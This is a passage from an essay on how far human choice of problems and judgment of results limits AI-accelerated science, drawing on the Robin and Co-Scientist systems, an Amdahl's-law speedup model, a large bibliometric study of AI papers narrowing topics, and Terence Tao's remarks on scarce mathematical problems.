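In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) overstated Robin's part when they wrote that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven." People picked the disease and designed the sequence of steps that Robin follows, and its data analysis relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

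People also needed to check Robin's assessment of significance. In Robin's analysis, ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, but when people analyzed the experiment, they found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses show that the drug helped, but the difference would matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to spend years on it.

The idea was also fairly close to existing work, since an earlier paper had shown that a related drug helps these cells clear debris. Robin's makers say in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the idea was not yet a "move 37" moment, meaning a leap like the AlphaGo move that astonished Go experts in 2016. They have since confirmed some of the results in cells taken directly from human eyes, but ripasudil still needs trials in patients with the disease.

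These cases suggest that people can hand over much of experimental taste and keep problem selection, though the problems were not very open-ended. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls most of the hypotheses straightforward, along the lines of "this drug will work for that." Handing over the experimental choices also makes it harder to set the problem. Kohli reports that scientists who use such systems have to state their problem extremely precisely, or the system may find a solution that breaks an assumption they didn't think to mention. A colleague with the same general knowledge would probably have made that assumption too.

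### A figure to avoid

It is unclear how much the specialists' choices added to Co-Scientist's results. Three of the five drugs they picked worked, but Gottweis and colleagues do not report tests of the 25 the specialists passed over. If half of those would also have worked, the specialists did little better than if they had picked at random.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) gives the best-known answer to this kind of question, but nobody should rely on it. The paper claimed to study more than 1,000 scientists at a company that was introducing an AI tool for designing materials. Supposedly, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and the most productive tenth raised their output by 81% because they had the judgment to reject the tool's bad suggestions. These results were almost exactly what the human-direction view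 would predict.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in the paper, said the same. The paper's figures still appear in older articles. Quanta Magazine, for example, kept its account of the study but marked every reference to it with an asterisk. Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, describes the paper as a notorious fraud that got the debate over AI and science off to a bad start.

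MIT's statement doesn't show that the paper's conclusion is false. Good judgment may well be worth more to a scientist who has a tool that produces thousands of suggestions. A company could test this by having experts pick half of the candidates it makes and picking the rest at random.

### A limit on speed

Even if people choose well, they may choose slowly. Suppose that a project takes 100 weeks, and that scientists spend 20 of them choosing what to do and judging the results. If a tool does the other 80 weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 weeks, which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. The general formula is

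speedup = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

where h is the share of the work that people keep and s is how many times faster the tool does the rest. A tool that is 100 times as fast gets the project down to 20.8 weeks, a speedup of 4.8. No tool can speed it up more than 5 times, because the 20 weeks of human work would remain even if everything else were instant. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The same limit applies to one scientist's output. If tools did everything else, she could direct at most five projects in the time one used to take. An institute could run more projects by hiring more scientists, but each project would still take at least 20 weeks if its decisions had to be made one after another.

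The 20% is only an illustration, and tools could lower it. If a good summary of the evidence let scientists choose and judge in half the time, the project would take 18 weeks, a speedup of about 5.6, and the limit on the speedup would rise to 10. But hurried choices can be worse. If the questions were half as fruitful, then by the logic of Agrawal and colleagues' formula the team would be only 2.8 times as productive as it was without tools, which is less than if it had not hurried.

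A stronger reply is that experiments may be slower than people. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into time that AI can shorten and time that it can't:

total time = compressible time / acceleration + incompressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are incompressible, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. They suppose that very advanced AI could do the mental work 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast:

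24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project is then 10 times as fast, and the biology takes up most of the time that is left. But this calculation lets the AI make nearly all the choices. If people kept 20% of the original project, or 7.2 months of the mental work, it would look like this:

7.2 + 16.8/100 + 9/25 + 3 ≈ 10.7 months

The project is now only about 3.4 times as fast, and the scientists' choices take more than twice as long as the biology.

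If the same project ended with a three-year clinical trial that nobody could shorten, it would take 39.6 months with AI making the choices and 46.7 months with people making them, only about 18% longer. Human direction slows research most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where a test takes minutes, and least in medicine, where many people most want faster progress.

According to Hebenstreit and colleagues, Insilico Medicine reported taking a drug for lung scarring from the start of discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of the usual five or six years. The later testing has taken much longer. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in its final-stage trial only in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

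Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers what would limit such acceleration. Most rated the need for human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit, but all eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate one. The sample is small, and "strategic direction" covers only part of the choosing and judging in a project. Nearly all of the researchers also doubted that AI could speed up hypothesis generation 100-fold, which gave them less reason to see human thinking as the bottleneck.

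### Looking where the data are

Tools can also influence which problems people choose. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

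Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which is some evidence against the explanation that better-funded or more ambitious scientists simply adopt AI sooner.

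To measure the range of topics, they used another model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared the spread of samples of AI papers with that of samples of other papers. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

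AI papers cover a range of topics 4.63% smaller than other papers do. The abstract says that adopting AI "shrinks" the range by this much, but any narrowing of science as a whole must so far be much smaller, because fewer than one paper in 100 uses AI. Some of the gap might also come from wording, since papers that use the same methods describe them in similar terms.

Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, whereas a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. They compare this to searching under a lamp post because the light is better there. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so they are among the most likely to be neglected.

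This concern applies even to the human-direction view's best cases. Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem include plentiful data or a good simulator, so a scientist who follows them will stay with problems that already have one or the other. In the study, people were choosing the problems, and most of the AI was narrow, such as programs that classify images. Keeping people in charge evidently doesn't guarantee that they will choose the problems they would have chosen without the tools.

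It is harder to show that the tools led anyone to choose those problems. Scientists who already had plenty of data may have been the first to find AI useful, in which case AI papers would cluster on those problems even if nobody had changed topic. Following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would help separate the two explanations. Career incentives could plausibly cause such a shift. Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, told Quanta Magazine that grants and publications come more easily for work that uses AI, and she wondered what research was going without funding as a result.

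Moving toward problems with more data can also be sensible. If a tool makes one kind of problem ten times easier to solve, a good scientist should probably work on more of those problems. But research suffers when thousands of scientists make the same choice and few are left to work on anything else, much as Fantl's AI agents crowded onto the same projects.

General AI might reduce the pull, since a system with broad knowledge may need less data from the field itself, but the study's early figures for the period since ChatGPT appeared look much like those for older tools. Hao and colleagues suggest using AI to collect new kinds of data as well as to analyze existing data. AlphaFold depended on people who had spent decades measuring proteins one at a time, long before anyone could have trained an AI system on the results.

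### When good problems run short

In mathematics, people now direct general, extremely fast tools, and choosing a problem has become the hard part. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued in September 2026 that promising problems are now the scarce resource. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that AI is mining the stock of good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion."

In Tao's account, mathematicians used to find promising problems partly by sensing which ones were just within reach. AI has made so many problems easy that this sense no longer works well in many areas, and there is no clear line between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. Companies make this worse when they announce their successes but not their failures, because the failures would show which problems AI can't solve.

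This somewhat supports the human-direction view, because it suggests human taste becomes more valuable as machines get better at everything else. It also shows that the speed limit applies most strongly where the rest of the work is fast. When a proof takes hours, a mathematician spends most of the project looking for the next good question, so a machine that could find such questions would be worth more than an even faster prover. In most of biology, experiments are still slow enough that this limit is hard to notice.

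Tao also worries about secrecy. Even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop, so mathematicians have a reason to keep their best questions to themselves. Young researchers learn what a good question looks like largely from the questions others share. If mathematicians stop sharing them, human taste may become harder to acquire just as it becomes more valuable, and AI systems will also have fewer examples to learn from.
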